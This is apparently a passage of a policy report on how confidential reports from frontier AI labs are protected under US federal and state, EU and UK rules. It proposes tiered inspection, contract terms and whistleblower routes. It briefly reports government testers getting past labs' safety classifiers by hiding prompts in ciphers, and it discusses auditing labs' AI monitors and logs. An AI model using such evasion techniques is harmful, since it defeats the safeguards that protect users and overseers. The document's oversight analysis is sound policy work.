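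The exemption only applies to requests from outside. It doesn't stop an official from showing the file to another agency or describing it to a friend. The Trade Secrets Act makes the second a crime. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and be imprisoned for up to a year. But prosecutions are very rare, and the company itself can't sue under the Act. The Act also refers to current federal employees, so it may not cover an official who leaves for a rival lab and discloses the secrets there. The company would then have to rely on ordinary trade-secret law.

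In 2002, Congress gave stronger protection to information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about securing critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Once the department accepts a file as protected critical infrastructure information, officials can't release it under federal or state records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Readers must have training and a need to know, but they don't need a clearance. A description of how a lab guards its model weights might qualify, because the government counts information technology among the critical sectors. A compute breakdown probably wouldn't, because it contains little information about security.

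This protection covers only what a company volunteers, so a mandatory reporting scheme couldn't rely on it. Because officials can't use the protected copy to regulate the company, a lab could use the protection to report a weakness in its own defences without inviting a penalty.

None of these three protections puts any duty on the lab, which can publish the same figures the next day and give the work behind them to a researcher of any nationality.

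Safeguards Information is closer to classification. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this category for unclassified details of nuclear plant security, such as alarm layouts and guards' response plans. A reader must have a need to know and pass an FBI criminal records check and a background check, but doesn't need a clearance or US citizenship. Unattended papers must be kept in a locked container, and a computer that holds the information can't be on a network open to unauthorised users. Wilful disclosure can be a crime.

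A similar category for AI would solve most of the hiring problem, because a Canadian engineer could pass the checks. It would do more harm to publishing, because the nuclear rule binds everyone who holds the information, including the company that wrote it. A power plant can't publish its own guard plan, but it has no reason to want to. If the same rule covered training methods, a lab couldn't publish its main research. An AI version should therefore cover only the details of a lab's defences, such as the rules that trigger its monitors, which a sensible lab wouldn't publish anyway. Creating the category would require an act of Congress, and the nuclear statute is a decent template because it requires the commission to use the minimum restrictions necessary and lets courts review whether the category applies.

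### State, European and British rules

Labs already send confidential reports under newer rules written for AI.

| Place | Who receives the reports | Who may read them | Who else may get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Staff with "a specific need to know" | Legislature, governor, state agencies and federal government, for incident and employee reports |
| New York, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Staff "authorized to know" | Other government bodies, for incident reports and internal-use summaries |
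| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office | Officials under a duty of confidentiality | National regulators under the same duty |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Depends on each agreement | Depends on each agreement |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large labs to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. A lab may also cut trade secrets and security details from the documents it must publish, but it has to explain the cuts where it can and keep the full text for five years, so the state can later check whether the lab redacted honestly. Labs face penalties of up to $1 million under the statute, which sets no penalty for officials who leak.

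California can pass on reports under a clause that mentions incidents and employees' complaints but not the summaries of internal use. Kwon and Casper treat the clause as a general power to transmit reports, but its wording is narrower. On a strict reading, California could hold the best regular account of a lab's internal models without clear authority to send it to CAISI.

SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a lab and a federal agency. If a classified contract forbade a lab to discuss certain research with uncleared people, the lab could leave that research out of its report to California. Heavier use of classified contracts could therefore cut off information to the regulator that currently receives it most regularly.

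New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a lab to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. California officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and national security before sharing a report, while New York officials "may consider" them.

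New York's exemption from its public-records law extends to any other government body that receives a report. But a New York statute can't change the records law of Texas or the federal government, so protection for a copy held by a federal agency would depend on Exemption 4. The New York exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to risk assessments made under section 1421, but section 1422 requires the quarterly summaries. A court would probably interpret the exemption to cover the summaries despite the error, and the state's ordinary trade-secret exemption might protect them if it didn't, but the legislature should correct the reference before the first summaries arrive.

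In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would spare each state from building its own system, though a single store of every lab's reports would be a better target for spies.

These rules were still changing in late 2026. By November, New York had opened registration for large labs, and Attorney General Letitia James had set up a team to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, Governor Newsom had ordered recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent checks, auditors embedded in labs and wider incident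 reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On November 18, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). As it puts SB 53 into practice, California has to decide, among other things, how to sort incoming incident information, according to Ziosi's Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026).

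The federal government could still disrupt these arrangements. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws does not itself override any of them. But the order led to a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and Congress could override them outright by passing a law.

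Labs can challenge state laws too. In December 2025, xAI sued over a separate California law that requires AI companies to publish information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. A lab that reports in confidence would have a weaker complaint than xAI's, since its competitors wouldn't see what it reports.

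In Europe, the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only information they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to follow a year later. The code of practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply, calls for reports on how a model has been used, including to develop other models. But Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed reports are due only when a lab puts a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the AI Office mainly gets a high-level description of the lab's safety processes and reports of serious incidents, which limits how much the Act's strong confidentiality rules can help the regulator.

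Britain relies on voluntary agreements with labs. No law requires them to give the AI Security Institute access to their models, and the government's published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI aren't legally binding. Charnock and colleagues report that both companies still gave the institute and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Government testers found ways past the filters, including hiding prompts in ciphers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

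British freedom-of-information law has exemptions for commercial interests and for information given in confidence. The British government also marks nearly all its routine papers "Official", a label that requires no security clearance. It can give a lab's report this label without restricting the lab's original or classifying the report in the American sense. The weakness of the British approach is that a lab can stop cooperating whenever it wants.

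### A design in three tiers

Confidentiality doesn't make a report true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. A regulator could get better evidence while holding fewer secrets if it divided the information by where people read it:

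- **In ordinary confidential reports:** aggregate figures, such as capital share, a normalised compute breakdown, and the number of incidents at each level of severity.
- **On the lab's premises:** training methods, the monitors' detection rules and the full incident log. Inspectors read these at the lab and take away their conclusions.
- **In classified channels:** only threat information that comes from the government, such as intelligence about a spy service. A few cleared employees read it at a government site.

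Charnock and colleagues propose something similar, with summaries for the public and sensitive detail for regulators or trusted third parties over secure transfer systems. Inspection is more secure because the agency never holds a copy that someone could steal or leak. A training method that inspectors read at the lab should also stay outside the Freedom of Information Act. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data kept by a private research group were not agency records, even though the government had funded the research and had a right to see the data. The government would also have a weaker claim to control the method, and it would need that control to classify it. The inspectors' notes would be government records, so they should leave out the technical detail.

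Inspectors don't have to read everything. Suppose a lab's monitors raised 12,000 alerts in a quarter and the lab dismissed nearly all of them as harmless. An inspector picks 60 of the dismissed alerts at random. If the lab was wrong about 5% of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

If the lab was wrong about only 1%, the chance falls to about 45%, and the inspector would need roughly 300 alerts to get back to 95%. A small team could handle either number. But a sample of alerts can't include events the monitors missed, so inspectors also need to stage a few violations and check whether each one triggers an alert.

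A lab could alter its log between visits. To prevent that, it could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's log. Comparing labs is harder, because an inspector can't examine two companies' training methods together. The inspectors' findings should also go to the regulator unredacted, as Khan proposes for labs' own reports.

Embedded auditors like those California is considering could do this work. So could the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use for the classified benchmark. One such centre, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has experience in both AI and cybersecurity.

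Keeping the details private may also make labs more honest. Charnock and colleagues warn that a lab under pressure to publish may avoid looking too closely at its own practices, for fear of what it would have to report. They think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic for figures nobody outside the lab can check, so there is good reason to inspect labs.

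The three tiers fit the encryption findings of 2026 less well, because an attack on widely used encryption comes from the lab but is more dangerous than most classified files. Under this design, the method would stay on an isolated computer at the lab, where government cryptographers would examine it, and the government would classify only its own list of vulnerable military systems. That works only if the lab is secure, so on-site inspection requires security standards for the lab, such as those RAND outlined.

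### Terms a lab could ask for

Labs will still send some reports to the agency. Before sending one, a lab could ask the agency to sign six short terms. The time limits in these terms are only suggestions.

1. Sending you this report gives you no ownership of the information in it and no control over it. You control only your copy.
2. You will treat the report as unclassified unless an official with original classification authority decides otherwise in writing, marks the passages and describes the damage a leak would cause.
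3. The official will decide within 30 days. If we hear nothing, the report stays unclassified.
4. We may appeal to someone outside your agency, who will answer within 30 days. The people who wrote the passages may take part.
5. Whatever you decide about your copy, we may keep, use and publish ours.
6. You will keep your copy on a computer with no internet connection, log every reader, tell us within 24 hours if you suspect a breach, and delete the copy as soon as records law allows.

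Most of these would help with a careless or overcautious agency. A determined one is another matter.

| Term | Against a determined agency | Against theft by a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer of ownership or control | Strong evidence if the lab has to dispute a classification, but other agencies haven't signed | No help |
| Written decision | Stops informal secrecy, but an official with authority can write the decision | No help |
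| Deadline | Weak, because the executive order lets officials classify later | No help, and the file needs protection while the lab waits |
| Outside appeal | Catches mistakes, though another official may defer to the agency | No help |
| Lab's copy stays free | The most valuable term, but export controls and informal pressure remain | No help, and the lab's copy may be the easier one to steal |
| Secure storage | Little help, except that the log shows who read the file | Good protection for the agency's copy only |

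The terms are weaker than they look because CAISI's signature doesn't bind the NSA, and no agency can sign away the president's power over classification. Courts are also reluctant to read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, and the usual remedy when the government breaks a contract is money. A lab might at least be compensated. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company had given the government trade secrets while a statute promised to keep them confidential. The Supreme Court held that breaking such a promise could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government must pay. The company had no such claim for data it had submitted without that promise. A lab should therefore get the promise before disclosing anything, preferably from Congress. The same six terms in a statute would bind every agency and could give the lab a right to sue.

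Officials would object most to the fifth term, because a lab could report a working attack on power-grid software and then publish it while the agency treated its own copy as Secret. A reasonable compromise is for the lab to give 30 days' notice before publishing anything the agency has classified in its own copy. The agency could use the time to persuade the lab not to publish, warn the grid's operators or seek a court order. Officials might also respond to the deadline by classifying everything on day 29 to be safe, so the second term requires them to mark particular passages and describe the damage that publishing them would cause.

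Five of the six terms don't protect against theft. That isn't a reason to prefer classification, because an agency can isolate a computer and vet readers without classifying the disclosures. The nuclear regulator, for example, vets people before they can read Safeguards Information, which is unclassified. Classification would mainly add heavier criminal penalties.

### Whistleblowers and legislators

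An employee who thinks a lab's report is false needs someone to tell. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The lab can't punish them for reporting if they reasonably believe that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If reporting contributed to an employee's firing, the lab has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

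SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a narrow group of people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. An engineer who trains models and notices that the compute figures are wrong may not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 itself also doesn't protect telling a journalist or a legislator.

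The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, although New York's general labour law protects some reports of dangers to public health or safety. In every state, a 2016 federal law gives immunity from trade-secret claims to anyone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It wouldn't cover someone who reported something alarming but legal, such as a month in which nobody reviewed the AI's changes to the training code.

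Classification would close most of these routes. A state attorney general's staff usually have no clearances, so an employee who described a classified part of the report to them could be committing a crime. The employee would have to use the official channels for classified information, such as an agency's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. These channels exclude the state officials who enforce SB 53 and RAISE.

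Legislators can get unclassified reports more easily too. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't entitle an agency to withhold anything from Congress, and the laws on critical infrastructure and Safeguards Information both allow disclosure to committees. Members of Congress can see classified files without a clearance, but their staff need one, and most of the people with time to check a compute breakdown are staff. Confidentiality is also weakest here, because a committee can subpoena a lab's report and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in a hearing.

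State legislators get less information. California legislators will receive an incident report if officials choose to send it. Starting in January 2027, they will also receive an anonymised annual summary. New York's annual report begins in 2028 and goes to the governor, party leaders and senior members of two committees. So few labs are large enough to have to report incidents that readers could often guess which lab had one, and officials may remove almost everything useful to prevent this. It would be better to let a few legislators from each party read the full reports at the agency, with a technical adviser who has signed a confidentiality agreement.
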